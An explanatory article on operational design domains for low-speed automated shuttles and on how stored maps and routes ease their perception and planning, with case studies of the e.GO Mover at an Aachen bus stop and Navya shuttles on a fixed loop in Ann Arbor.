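# Operational design domains for automated shuttles on fixed routes and on demand, and how maps reduce the work of perception and planning

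## Operational design domains and how an automated shuttle drives

An automated shuttle is a small passenger vehicle that drives itself on roads within a limited area, such as a university campus, a business park or the last stretch between a station and people's homes. It is also called a "people mover", although airports use that term for trains on a guideway. Some shuttles provide a fixed-route service, following a set route with set stops. Others provide an on-demand service, in which the stops and the route between them depend on bookings.

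Manufacturers design automated shuttles to operate only on certain roads, at certain speeds, and in certain weather and traffic. Together, these conditions are called the shuttle's operational design domain (ODD). When the domain is narrow enough that developers know which streets the shuttle will use, they can survey those streets in advance and store much of what it would otherwise have to work out while driving, such as where the lanes run, how fast to take a bend and where to pull in. The shuttle's sensors and software work out the rest during the trip.

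### What an ODD contains

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, the document in which the engineering society SAE International sets the vocabulary of driving automation. The April 2021 version, quoted in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024), defines an ODD as the "operating conditions" under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include limits of weather, geography and time of day, as well as road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

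J3016 also grades automation from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the system can drive with no ODD limits. Automated shuttles belong at Level 4. A Level 4 system does all the driving inside its ODD and, if something goes wrong, brings the vehicle to a safe state without help. At Level 3, a person has to be ready to take over. The level describes the system's design, so during testing a Level 4 shuttle may still carry a safety operator, a trained person who can take over the driving.

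J3016 does not specify how to write down an ODD. *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) provides a scheme with three top-level classes. Scenery elements are things with a fixed position, such as lanes, junctions, signs and traffic lights. A drawbridge is also scenery, because it stays in the same place even when it opens. Environmental conditions include weather, dust and smoke, light, and data connections. Dynamic elements are things that move, including the shuttle itself.

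For an imaginary shuttle on a 3 km loop, a short ODD could look like this:

| Class | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | A mapped 3 km loop of local roads with six stops and two junctions with traffic lights; dry or wet surface | All other roads; snow or ice on the surface; roadworks that shift the lane |
| Environmental conditions | Daylight; rain below 2.5 mm per hour; light snowfall; a working mobile data connection | Darkness; heavier rain; fog with visibility under 200 m |
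| Dynamic elements | Shuttle speed up to 25 km/h, or 15 km/h in rain; cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians | Processions and other crowds on the carriageway |

Even a specification this short needs rules for interpreting it. Under ISO 34503, a general attribute includes every more specific condition under it. "Rain" without a number would include a cloudburst, so the developer of a system that can handle only light rain has to specify a maximum intensity. Shakeri describes a "permissive" reading, under which any value is acceptable for an attribute that the specification leaves out. The table has no entry for wind, so under that reading this shuttle could run in a gale unless the developer adds a wind limit.

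The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of carmakers and ride-hailing firms, advises developers to build an ODD from specific mapped roads rather than from road categories such as "minor arterial", which authorities apply inconsistently (AVSC, 2020). Developers pick the route, record its fixed features and local weather, test the vehicle there to find out what it must avoid, and then write the description. The consortium's model ODD covers central Detroit in daylight at up to 35 mph (56 km/h). It allows light snowfall but excludes snow lying on the road, an important distinction for shuttles in cold places.

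### The design, the weather and the permit

An ODD is a property of a vehicle, although people often use the term for the place where a shuttle runs. Changing a sensor may therefore change the ODD even if every street stays the same. Local conditions, such as snow, are properties of the town and exist whether or not any vehicle can handle them. A permit is a legal act that covers an operating area, meaning the roads or district where a particular service may run. National approval rules determine what the permit must contain.

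ISO 34503 has two terms for the conditions in a place. The target operational domain is the set of conditions a vehicle should expect where it will be deployed, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around it at a given moment. The standard is inconsistent about how the target domain relates to the ODD. In one passage, the target domain is larger than the ODD in many cases. In another, the ODD of any vehicle operating in a place should contain the whole target domain. In a third, either is possible. The third is the realistic one. If conditions in a town can fall outside the ODD, the developer needs measures for dealing with them.

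Shakeri, who works at the German Aerospace Center, defines the operational design domain (ODD) with set notation. The operational domain (OD) is the set of all possible combinations of values for the attributes that matter. An ODD specification is a list of statements about those attributes, joined by "and", so it is either true or false for any one combination. The ODD is the subset of the OD for which the specification is true. Shakeri adds that the ODD taxonomy in the ISO standard is misnamed, since it sorts the attributes of the operational domain and describes no particular vehicle.

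Take a town with three roads and one kind of bad weather:

OD = {loop, school lane, bypass} × {clear, snow}

That makes six combinations. Suppose the specification for a shuttle reads "the road is not the bypass, and the surface is clear". Then

ODD = {(loop, clear), (school lane, clear)}

Shakeri's model has no permit in it, but a permit fits in as one more set. If the authority has approved the loop and attached no condition about weather,

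Permit = {(loop, clear), (loop, snow)}

The service can run only where the permit and the ODD overlap, which is only at (loop, clear). On a snowy morning the state is (loop, snow), which is inside the permit but outside the ODD, so the shuttle has to stay in the depot. School lane on a clear day is inside the ODD, but the permit doesn't cover it.

A careful operator picks the operating area from roads that the operational design domain (ODD) already includes. Conditions on those roads can still fall outside the ODD at any hour because of snow, fog or a crowd.

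### A standard for slow vehicles on predefined routes

ISO 22737, *Intelligent transport systems* (2021), covers low-speed Level 4 automated driving on predefined routes. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International described it as the first international safety standard for Level 4 systems. Siddartha Khastgir of WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, led the group that developed it. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue still listed the first edition, from July 2021, as the published version and showed no successor.

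Low speed means at most 8.89 metres per second, or 32 km/h. The manufacturer has to define the ODD, which must state at least:

- the speed limit
- the type of area, for instance a dedicated roadway or a pedestrian path
- the predefined routes
- lighting conditions
- weather conditions
- road conditions
- whether vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, are present
- whether static obstacles may stand in the shuttle's way
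- what data connections the system needs

The standard defines a predefined route as a trajectory that exists before the trip starts. The route has a length and a curvature but no width. The shuttle may manoeuvre only within the drivable area, a strip around the route. If something blocks the strip, the system can ask the dispatcher, the person or control centre that oversees the vehicle remotely, to confirm that the shuttle may briefly leave it. Without that confirmation, the shuttle must stop.

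"Predefined" is a broader term than "fixed-route". In ISO's example, a passenger requests a destination through an app. If several stored routes lead there, the dispatcher, the passenger or the driving system picks one. An on-demand service can therefore meet the standard, as long as every path the shuttle might take is defined before it sets off.

ISO's performance requirements are modest. The shuttle must detect pedestrians moving at up to 8 km/h and cyclists at up to 25 km/h. In an emergency stop it may brake at no more than 4.9 m/s², and more gently if passengers are standing. Braking from 32 km/h at that limit takes about 8 metres and 1.8 seconds, plus the time the system needs to detect the danger. In 1.8 seconds a pedestrian at 8 km/h covers 4 metres, enough to cross a traffic lane. A running child can easily exceed 8 km/h, and ISO leaves it to local authorities, operators and manufacturers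 to set stricter requirements.

In the main tests, a pedestrian target and a cyclist target move into the shuttle's path, and a further test has the shuttle meet a hazard while turning a corner. False-positive tests check for needless reactions. Testers also run the shuttle in clear and blocked drivable areas, and they trigger a minimal risk manoeuvre, the stop the system makes by itself when it cannot safely go on. ISO describes these tests as basic validation, not exhaustive proof. If the system's functions change afterwards, whether the tests must be repeated depends on how critical the change is. The standard does not prescribe any sensor, but it requires a data recorder that keeps at least the last 30 seconds before a collision or an emergency stop. A shuttle whose recorder is full must not start driving.

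### One pass along a street

Suppose the shuttle is driving its loop at 20 km/h, with a stop 100 metres ahead, a cyclist in front and a parked van on the right. Its automated driving system, the hardware and software that do the driving, repeats five tasks many times a second. Most of these tasks can use a high-definition (HD) map, which is machine-readable and records lanes, kerbs, signs, signals and landmarks to centimetre accuracy. HD maps are expensive to make and keep up to date.

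Localisation software works out the vehicle's position. Satellite positioning can be metres off between tall buildings, so the software compares landmarks its sensors detect, such as lamp posts and the corners of houses, with the same landmarks on the map, and adjusts its estimate of the position until they match.

An automated shuttle perceives its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. These sensors detect objects such as cyclists, vans and kerbs. A map makes perception easier. If it records the position of a traffic light, the software can look for the light in a small part of the camera image, though it still needs the camera to tell whether the light is red. If it records the outline of a wall, the software is less likely to mistake the wall for a lorry.

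Prediction estimates what other road users will do in the next few seconds, for example that a cyclist will probably swing out to pass a van. Lane geometry helps with these estimates because most traffic follows the lanes, though pedestrians are much less likely to.

The planner chooses the shuttle's path and speed. On a known route, developers can store much of this information as reference data, which are values saved for a location before the trip. One example is the planning speed, which the planner may reduce but not exceed. Some shuttles also follow a path that engineers recorded in advance, often called a virtual rail. The planner must still decide during the trip whether to wait behind a cyclist.

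Control turns the plan into commands to the steering, motor and brakes, and corrects the vehicle when it drifts off the planned path. The map helps least with this step. It stores gradients and bends, so the controller can prepare for them, but the vehicle can only measure the grip of a wet road while driving on it.

A map helps in these ways only with things that stay put. In the terms of ISO 34503, it can hold only the unchanging part of the scenery, such as the position of a traffic light but not its colour. ISO's map-database specification 22726, in the *Intelligent transport systems* series, has a separate part for static map data. Some objects are only partly static. AVSC mentions dustbins, which regularly appear at the same roadside but are hard to fit into a static model because their outline is different each time.

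Pedestrians are not on the map. If somebody steps out from behind a parked van, even an accurate map still shows an empty lane, and the shuttle can avoid a collision only if its sensors detect the person. ISO 22737 includes such hidden pedestrians and cyclists among its typical hazards and notes that the sensors' field of view affects how early the shuttle detects them. A developer could mark a blind corner on the map if a wall causes it, but could not mark in advance one caused by a van that was not there the day before.

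### Leaving the ODD

A shuttle must also detect when it is about to leave its ODD. The geographical edge is easy to detect because the software can compare the shuttle's position, obtained through localisation, with a stored boundary, or geofence. A Level 4 vehicle does not cross this boundary in normal operation. Detecting snow, fog or a failing data link, however, requires live information.

In Shakeri's model, the software checks each statement of the specification against current conditions, and if all of them are true, the shuttle is inside its ODD. On the snowy morning, "the surface is clear" is false, so the shuttle is outside it. The logic is simple, but measuring the conditions is difficult. A vehicle without a smoke detector cannot evaluate a statement about smoke, and Shakeri concedes that measurement techniques remain largely without standards. According to AVSC, "moderate rain"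 in an ODD is a label for human readers that stands for how much the rain obscures the sensors, and the vehicle need not measure rainfall. It may infer the problem from other data, or the fleet's operations centre may send a weather report.

A shuttle that checks only current conditions may already be on snow when it detects that it has left its operational design domain (ODD). ISO 34503 therefore calls for predicting when the shuttle will reach the ODD boundary, early enough to act. A fixed loop makes part of this prediction easier, because the shuttle's next kilometre is known and its scenery is on the map, but the map doesn't show the weather ahead. A developer can also write some tolerance into the boundary. One of ISO's examples is an ODD that includes heavy rain for up to two minutes.

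The vehicle's response depends on how close it is to the boundary. The system can switch to a degraded mode and continue with reduced performance, as the imaginary shuttle does when it stays within its ODD by slowing from 25 to 15 km/h in rain. When an exit is imminent, a Level 3 system can request that a person take over. A Level 4 shuttle cannot rely on a passenger to do so, and must be able to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which a crash is less likely.

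Under ISO 22737, a shuttle that is about to violate its ODD must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre that ends at a standstill, and must warn its passengers and other road users. It must perform the same manoeuvre after a failure that affects the driving, after losing a safety-critical radio link, or when it meets a hazard it cannot resolve. The shuttle then reports its state and cannot return even to standby until the dispatcher confirms that this is safe. Passengers and dispatchers can also trigger an emergency stop if the system misses a danger.

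All this requires the vehicle to recognise many conditions, and training a separate detector for each is slow. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models, general AI models that process images and text together, could recognise such conditions without extra training. The researchers, several of them from Volkswagen, collected ten images for each of 232 conditions, 2,320 in all. These were 96 scenery elements, 55 road markings, 27 signs, 12 kinds of weather and 42 "trigger conditions", such as a sign that has become hard to read. They left out pedestrians and vehicles because specialised detectors already handle them well. Each image had one label, and they measured recall, the share of images for which the model named that label.

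The instructions had a large effect on recall. Given a plain list of all 232 labels, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached a recall of 0.40. Splitting the job among five "experts", each covering a topic such as weather or signs, raised this to 0.59, and adding step-by-step reasoning for each expert raised it to 0.73. Some changes lowered recall. It fell to 0.22 when the model first had to name the type of street and then look only for conditions that fit it, because an early mistake ruled out the right answer later.

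The team compared four models using the best instructions. They also ran an adapted version on Mapillary Vistas, a public collection of street images with fewer and coarser categories. There they could measure precision too, which is the share of a model's detections that were correct.

| Model | Recall, 232 conditions | Recall, weather only | Recall, Mapillary Vistas | Precision, Mapillary Vistas |
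|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

Ünal and colleagues consider 0.73 too low for a model that serves as the only ODD sensor on board, because any condition it misses could let the system drive where it is unsafe. False alarms are also dangerous, because they can make a shuttle stop in dense traffic for no reason. Gemini found nearly everything in the Mapillary images, but almost three in ten of its detections were wrong. The 232-condition test has no figure for false alarms. Its images are also mostly daytime scenes, each chosen because it shows the condition clearly, so a model would probably do worse with images from a moving shuttle at dusk.

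However, all four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and 0.73 is not the method's upper limit. Speed and cost may be harder to improve, because the best instructions required about 24,000 tokens (word fragments) of text and five separate submissions for each image.

The researchers think the realistic use for now is auditing a route before the service starts, away from the vehicle and with people checking the results. A 3 km loop suits this well because somebody can photograph all of it in a morning.

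## The e.GO Mover at a bus stop in Aachen

The e.GO Mover is an electric minibus from Aachen, in western Germany. According to the trade magazine Motor Transport, it has nine seats and six standing places, and its makers presented it in 2018. From January 2020 to March 2022 it was the test shuttle in ACCorD, a research project on automated and connected driving with money from the German transport ministry. RWTH Aachen, the local technical university, led the project, and its partners included Ford, Vodafone and the city. Moove, which developed the Mover, was responsible for making it pull in at a bus stop by itself.

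### The argument from a known area

*Corridor for new mobility Aachen*, an early paper from the project by Kloeker, Kloeker and colleagues (2021), briefly makes the case for using maps. The Mover is to carry people first along a predefined route with defined points for getting on and off, and later on demand, independently of routes and stops. In both cases the developers know the operating space, which has geographical limits. Kloeker and colleagues conclude that maps and reference data for that place, such as planning speed and location-specific behaviour, can help the shuttle perceive its surroundings and act in traffic.

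Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The shuttle drives only inside a limited space.
2. The developers know that space, which means that they have surveyed it and the survey is still correct.
3. Data stored for the space make perception and planning easier or more reliable.
4. All this stays true when passengers choose where the shuttle goes.

The developers limit the space by choosing where the shuttle may go, and no experiment could refute that choice. Whether they know the space is partly an empirical question, because a survey can contain mistakes and a road can change afterwards. Whether stored data helps is entirely an empirical question. Measuring the benefit would require running the same software with and without the data and comparing the errors or the computing time.

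Kloeker and colleagues also use "ODD" more loosely than SAE does. They use it to mean the operating space, which excludes weather, light and traffic, so their argument covers only the fixed scenery. Their conclusion fits this limit because they claim only that maps "support" perception, not that maps replace it.

The argument is weakest when it moves to on-demand service. An on-demand area still has a boundary, but there is more to know inside it. A loop with seven bus stops has seven approaches to survey and test. If passengers could choose where to stop, the same shuttle might have to pull in anywhere along the loop, often between parked cars that aren't on any map.

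A developer can avoid much of this by letting the route vary but keeping the stops fixed. APEROL, another Aachen project, dealt with on-demand shuttles. RWTH Aachen planned its pilot around a vehicle based on the Mover, and Stadt Aachen, the city administration, expected trials on the university's Melaten campus from early 2020. *APEROL Schlussbericht von MAT.TRAFFIC GmbH* (2021), by Mathias, Dowideit and Nguyen, reports that most shuttle stops in the project's city-centre test area coincided with existing bus stops. Their company's main product was a computer simulation of Aachen's traffic that included an on-demand shuttle fleet. Such a simulation can help choose the fleet's size, but it cannot test whether a real shuttle finds the kerb.

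### From the map to the kerb

Kloeker and colleagues chose the bus stop because every shuttle has to serve one and because researchers had mostly worked on private cars and paid little attention to bus stops. Their design combines the map with live perception.

Suppose the stop is 50 metres ahead. The map supplies the drivable corridor and the speed limits along it, so the planner has a path and a maximum speed before the sensors have detected anything.

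Next, the localisation software works out where the shuttle is in the corridor, using landmarks that the sensors detect. Cameras and lidar complement each other. A camera measures the direction of an object well but its distance poorly. Lidar measures both accurately, but it returns fewer points than a camera has pixels, and it records how strongly a surface reflects instead of its colour.

The perception software also looks for pedestrians, cyclists and animals, any of which can change the trajectory.

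The planner uses all this to compute a path and a speed for the next few seconds. These must avoid collisions and keep the ride comfortable, so the shuttle begins to slow well before the stop.

The controller, which carries out the plan, has two parts. A feed-forward part calculates in advance which commands the plan requires, and a closed-loop part corrects any remaining error, for example when a side wind pushes the shuttle off its planned path.

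Stopping at a kerb requires a more exact position than following a lane. In *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Reid, Houts and colleagues used the dimensions of US roads and vehicles to calculate how accurately a car must know its position to stay in its lane. On local streets the error should be below 10 cm 95% of the time, with an outer limit of 29 cm. These numbers depend on the free space between the car and the edge of the lane, but a shuttle at a bus stop deliberately pulls in close to the kerb. If the planner aims for a gap of 10 cm, an error of 10 cm towards the kerb makes the tyres scrape along it, and the same error away from the kerb leaves passengers a gap of 20 cm to step across. An error of 29 cm towards the kerb, which is just tolerable in a lane, could put the shuttle's side over the pavement where people are waiting.

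The angle matters too, because if a 5-metre vehicle stands half a degree askew, the gap is about 4 cm wider at one end than at the other.

At the stop, the shuttle's position relative to the kerb matters, and good coordinates do not guarantee that it is right. If the shuttle's estimated position is off by 8 cm and the kerb on the map is off by 5 cm, the planner can misjudge the gap by up to 13 cm. Measuring the kerb directly with a sensor avoids both errors but adds a smaller one. Kloeker and colleagues also stress the position relative to the kerb, because the shuttle moves towards the edge of the road and people stand close to it.

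Parking, like pulling up to a bus stop, involves low speeds and short distances. According to *Computer vision in automated parking systems* (2021), measuring distance to within 10 to 15 cm is adequate for parking where a human driver would normally park, as long as the error varies little. A shuttle that aims for a 10 cm gap would need more accurate measurements.

Even a perfect measurement of a straight kerb gives the shuttle's distance from the kerb but not its position along it. The indoor robots in *High-Precision Docking of Differential-Drive Mobile Robots Through LiDAR and Vision Collaboration* (2026) have the same problem. They measure the front of a cabinet as a straight line and need a fixed tag to find their position along it. At a bus stop, the post with the sign could serve the same purpose as the tag.

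Kloeker and colleagues planned to test the shuttle first at a stop with no other road users, which limits the situations in which the safety operator might have to intervene. They planned to add crossing pedestrians and cyclists behind the vehicle later, followed by remote operation with nobody in the driver's place. This order makes sense, but people standing close to a moving vehicle are a large part of what makes a bus stop difficult, so success at an empty stop would show only that the shuttle can find the kerb.

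### Two meanings of "reference data"

Later in the same paper, "reference data" refers instead to an independent record of the shuttle's movements, which instruments beside the road produce. Engineers compare this record afterwards with the shuttle's own log of its position, orientation and speed. "Validation measurements" is a clearer name for the roadside record, because the shuttle does not use it to drive. An error in a stored planning speed makes the shuttle drive wrongly, whereas an error in the roadside record can lead the engineers to trust a bad system or to repair a good one.

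The check has to be independent because a vehicle cannot find an error in its map by using the same map. Suppose the map shows the kerb 20 cm too far into the road. A shuttle programmed to leave a 10 cm gap would stop 30 cm from the real kerb and log a perfect stop. An instrument on a lamp post would reveal the mistake.

Kloeker and colleagues planned to place measuring stations 60 to 100 metres apart. Each has two 128-layer lidars, two 4K cameras, a radio unit and a computer. The lidars cover the road within 50 metres of the station. The cameras point at the stretches in front of the neighbouring stations, so if a van hides a cyclist from one station, the next may still detect them. A station produces about 100 megabytes of raw data per second, too much for the mobile network, so its computer reduces the data to a list of objects. A central server merges the lists from all stations into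 one picture of the traffic, which it can also send to vehicles live. The target was to locate every road user to within 10 cm. *Highly accurate digital traffic recording as a basis for future mobility research* (Kloeker, Thomsen and colleagues, 2021) describes the mobile stations that a sister project, HDV-Mess, developed for temporary use.

In early August 2021, workers mounted 46 of these stations on street lamps on the Melaten campus, according to *Pressemitteilungen 2021* (2021), the press releases of ika, the university's automotive institute. The project's final report, *Korridor für neue Mobilität Aachen* by Klöker, Hülsen and colleagues (2022), describes the route as a public loop of 2.4 km with a roundabout, a four-way junction and seven bus stops. The stations are 30 to 70 metres apart, with more of them at the junction, the roundabout and the stops. Another 22 stations went up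 on a country road and a motorway. To protect privacy, the computers delete the images as soon as they have extracted the objects.

The stations can also introduce errors. Each one determines its position and orientation by matching its sensor data to a high-resolution map, so an error in that map shifts every trajectory the station records. Moove made the shuttle's landmark map from its own drives, so the two maps need not share the same errors, but the roadside check still depends on a map. A difference between the vehicle's and station's clocks also adds error. At 20 km/h, a shuttle covers 10 cm in 18 milliseconds, so a clock difference that small can use up the whole 10 cm target. The effect shrinks as the shuttle slows to a stop.

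Engineers therefore have to assess the roadside sensors before using them to judge a vehicle. *Framework for Quality Evaluation of Smart Roadside Infrastructure Sensors* (2023) presents a method for scoring a set-up on accuracy, latency (the delay before its data are available) and reliability. The paper tests the method on 248 combinations of sensors and computers, using an existing traffic dataset and simulated differences in sensor quality.

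### What the project built and measured

The project ran late. Klöker and colleagues blame the pandemic, the worldwide shortage of chips and the floods that hit the region in July 2021. The Mover's part of the project also shrank:

| Plan | Result by March 2022 |
|---|---|
| Campus stations ready in November 2020 | Ready in August 2021 |
| The Mover steers and brakes itself at a bus stop | A safety operator drives while the software runs in the background |
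| Pilot operation with a known group of people in August 2021 | Two test drives in November 2021, without the group |
| Linked stations check the complete system | Single stations check localisation, in one bus stop manoeuvre |

Moove equipped the Mover with five lidars, two on the roof for an all-round view and three in the front. To make the map, the engineers drove the campus loop and recorded lidar data together with precise positions from satellite navigation. They then extracted vertical landmarks (street lamps, signs, traffic lights and trees), which stay in place for years and look much the same in lidar data in any season. They compared the result with free aerial photographs from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia and corrected landmarks the software had misidentified. The map contains 1,207 landmarks, or about one for every two metres of road.

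The localisation software uses Monte Carlo localisation, which starts with many guesses about where the shuttle is. For each guess, it compares where the landmarks should appear with what the lidars detect, and it keeps the guesses that fit best. A second program, a Kalman filter, combines the result with satellite positions, wheel speeds and motion sensors, giving more weight to the more certain sources.

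Searching the whole campus for the right guess would take a lot of computing, so Moove's engineers restricted the search to the area around the satellite position and gave the software the shuttle's planned route. This applies the 2021 paper's argument that knowing the route makes a perception task smaller. Klöker and colleagues do not compare this with a run without the route, so it is unknown how much computing the route saved. An on-demand shuttle could use the same method once the dispatch system has assigned it a route, if the landmark map covers the whole area.

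For the test drives, the team closed parts of the loop on weekends. The software ran in shadow mode, meaning it received the sensor data and did its calculations but did not control the steering, motor or brakes. Over a full lap, the position it calculated differed from that of a precise satellite receiver on board by 17 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 9.5 cm. Errors in the receiver's position may account for some of this difference, which depended on the place and not on the speed. Klöker and colleagues suspect that buildings or trees blocked or reflected the satellite signals in some places.

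The roadside stations could have settled how accurate the shuttle's position estimates were, since they do not rely on the vehicle or its satellite receiver. For technical reasons, the team could use only individual stations on short stretches, and it evaluated a single approach to a bus stop. Close to the station, the shuttle's estimate differed from the station's measurement by an average of 15 cm. Nobody had yet established how accurate the station was. If it met its target of 10 cm, the shuttle's true average error could have been between 5 and 25 cm.

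Either way, 15 to 17 cm is poor for this purpose. To keep a vehicle in its lane on a local street, Reid and colleagues require errors to stay within 10 cm 95% of the time, though the comparison is rough because they count sideways and lengthwise errors separately. Klöker and colleagues concede that localisation has to improve before automated vehicles can use it, and they would like validation measurements accurate to a few centimetres.

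The trials did not show whether the Mover can stop close to a kerb, because a person was driving and the gap at the stop depended on that person's skill. Moove had developed a trajectory planner for the manoeuvre and tested it in simulation, but in shadow mode the controller did not drive the vehicle, so the team could not evaluate the planner's accuracy on the road. The project did show that the tools work together, from the landmark map through the test drive to the comparison with a roadside record. It did not reach on-demand driving, and the technology, particularly its safety, was not advanced enough for a pilot with the public.

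Moove filed for insolvency soon afterwards, on 19 October 2022, when it had 90 employees and was preparing for series production of the minibus and a delivery van. Motor Transport attributes the filing to a financing round that the company could not complete in time. According to Wischmeyer's *Moove files for insolvency* (2022), the Aachen carmaker e.GO Mobile and a subsidiary of the parts supplier ZF founded Moove as a joint venture in 2018. It had been independent since October 2021. The administrator hoped to find new investors, but it is unclear what then became of the company and its research shuttle. e.GO's successor filed for insolvency in March 2024, according to newmobility.news' *German EV manufacturer e.Go goes bust* (2024), and later shut down for good.

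The university planned to keep the measuring stations running for other research projects, and possibly for companies that wanted to test their own vehicles.

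## Navya shuttles on a stored path in Ann Arbor

When the Aachen project ended, a person was still driving the Mover. By then, two shuttles from the French manufacturer Navya had carried passengers in Ann Arbor, Michigan, for a year and a half. They used a simpler method than the one Moove planned for the Mover. Engineers stored the exact path the shuttle was to drive, and the shuttle followed it.

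Mcity, a public-private partnership at the University of Michigan that studies automated vehicles, ran the service from 4 June 2018 to 13 December 2019, mainly to find out how passengers and other road users react to a driverless shuttle. Mcity published the reasons for most of its choices. Navya later became GAMA, but Navya shuttles in American pilots still drove on fixed, pre-mapped routes in 2023.

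### A one-mile loop

Two electric, eleven-seat Navya Autonom shuttles ran on a two-stop loop of about one mile (1.6 km) at the university's North Campus Research Complex, according to Mcity's FAQ. They ran on weekdays between 9 am and 3 pm, and one came about every ten minutes when both were running. Only members of the university and their adult guests could ride, and they had to wear seat belts.

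Mcity's case study for other organisations explains why the loop was so short. The planners wanted an average wait of five minutes, which meant a shuttle every ten minutes if passengers arrived at random, and their budget allowed only two shuttles at a time. They limited the speed to 12 mph (19 km/h) for safety. To avoid holding up traffic, they looked for short stretches of road where other vehicles did not exceed 25 mph (40 km/h). They also ruled out gradients above 10% and wanted stops that people could reach without crossing a busy road.

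The project studied encounters with other people, so the route also had to be busy. It had 300 to 400% more road users during commuting hours than at midday, although the shuttles were not scheduled to run for most of those busier hours. The university owned the whole route, so the planners could install signs, stops and wireless equipment as they chose.

The loop included a car park with vehicles on both sides, a bus bay, pedestrian crossings and several kinds of junction with stop signs. At some junctions every driver has to stop, while at others the crossing traffic has priority and a turning driver must judge a gap. The shuttle stopped completely at every stop sign, which is more cautious than most human driving. Kolodge, Cicotte and Peng (2020) report in *Mcity Driverless Shuttle* that at certain junctions it then waited for the safety operator to restart it. They describe this as a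 precaution and concede that it is closer to Level 3 than to the Level 4 for which Navya designed the vehicle. Other services also left the hardest judgements to a person. According to the National Academies, operators of low-speed shuttles sometimes have instructions to drive left turns by hand because these cross the oncoming traffic.

The shuttle relied on lidar to detect obstacles. It determined its position by combining lidar with real-time kinematic (RTK) satellite positioning, in which a fixed receiver at a known location measures the errors in the satellite signals and transmits corrections to the vehicle. These corrections can reduce the position error to 1 or 2 cm. Mcity added cameras and microphones for its research but kept them separate from the sensors the shuttle used to drive. Neither lidar nor satellite positioning needs daylight, and testers noticed no significant difference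 in performance in the evening.

The service did not run in snow or heavy rain. This limit was set for the safety operator, who needed a good view of the road, rather than for the sensors. It was easy to check because operators took the shuttle out of service whenever the windscreen wipers had to run continuously.

### From a survey to a stored path

The preparation of a shuttle like this follows a fairly standard order:

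1. **Survey.** Somebody drives a lidar slowly along the route. In Ann Arbor this happened in the evenings or at night, with a police escort.
2. **Map.** Engineers join the scans into one three-dimensional cloud of points and delete whatever will not be there next time, such as pedestrians and passing cars.
3. **Path.** They record the line of a manual drive and smooth it. This line becomes the stored path.
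4. **Rules.** They give each stretch of the path a planning speed, and mark the stops and the yield points. A yield point is a place where the shuttle must wait until a defined area, such as a crossing, is clear.
5. **Tests.** The shuttle drives the route without passengers while engineers adjust the path and the rules.
6. **Operation.** The service starts, usually with a safety operator on board.

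*Towards a uniform process model for deploying and operating autonomous shuttles* (Rehrl, Piribauer and colleagues, 2020) describes this work based on trials in Austria. Setting up the map, the path and the vehicle takes about a month, but the whole process takes 6 to 18 months, largely because permissions can take up to nine months. Engineers adjust the path, speeds and junction stops by trial and error until the supplier and the trial's coordinator are satisfied. Each supplier has its own procedure, so a shuttle from another company needs a new set-up even on the same road.

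Trial and error can only correct problems that occur during the trials. Rehrl and colleagues found that new situations arose every day of operation, for example because of weather or changes to the road. They therefore recommend starting each day with a safety checklist and a test run without passengers.

Mcity did more testing than most shuttle operators. It ran its first Navya shuttle for 500 hours on a closed test site, where staff built a loop with the hazards they expected on campus. A cyclist rode in the same direction as the shuttle, a car crossed from the right, pedestrians approached from either side and an oncoming car passed close by. The staff then repeated the loop in the opposite direction. Next, they tested on the real route for several weeks and let the safety operators practise there before admitting passengers.

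### The sensor map and the road map

Navya's shuttles use two maps. *D3.4 Common Platform and HD map* (Konstantas, Mamlouk and colleagues, 2024) describes them as they were in 2024, so the maps used in Ann Arbor may have contained less.

The sensor map records what the lidar should detect along the route. To make it, staff fit any suitable vehicle with a box containing a lidar, a satellite antenna and motion sensors, and a person watches the recording on a tablet. Software then discards imprecise scans and joins the rest. People label some of the points by hand as road, building, vegetation and so on, and machine learning can label the others. During the trip, the localisation software matches the live scan to this map. The map also marks zones where the perception software should track obstacles particularly closely.

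The road map records the lanes and markings, the traffic rules, how the particular vehicle should behave at each place, and other data the driving software needs. Engineers derive the physical part from the sensor map, with some automation, and enter by hand what no scan can show, such as which road has priority. The driving software uses the road map to plan trips, control the speed and track objects. The file is much smaller than the sensor map, so the software can process it quickly.

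A single junction might appear in the two maps like this:

| At the junction | In the sensor map | In the road map |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | Points that form a post and a plate | A line where the shuttle must halt |
| Kerb | A low ridge of points | The edge of the lane |
| Pedestrian crossing | Stripes that reflect more light than the asphalt | An area that must be clear before the shuttle goes on |
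| Car parked there during the survey | Deleted | Absent |

A dense point cloud includes façades and kerbs, so it gives the software more to match than Moove's landmark map of Aachen did. But it also includes hedges and branches, which change shape as they grow.

If the sensor map is wrong or out of date, the shuttle may misjudge its position, whereas an error in the road map makes it act wrongly even when it has located itself correctly. For example, if the university gave priority to the crossing road at a junction and changed only the signs, the live scan would still match the sensor map almost perfectly. The shuttle would know its position to within a few centimetres but would drive into the junction under the old rule. A shuttle that does not read signs cannot detect such a change, so somebody has to report it to the map's editors.

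### What the stored path leaves to the software

A person who drives around the loop chooses a route, a lane, a line within the lane and a speed. The stored path settles everything except the speed. If *s* is the distance the shuttle has covered along the path, the planner only has to choose a speed *v* at each moment, within

0 ≤ *v* ≤ *v*ₚ(*s*)

where *v*ₚ(*s*) is the planning speed stored for that point. The planner no longer searches a two-dimensional street for a safe curve. It decides how fast to move along a line, and if it has any doubt it can choose zero.

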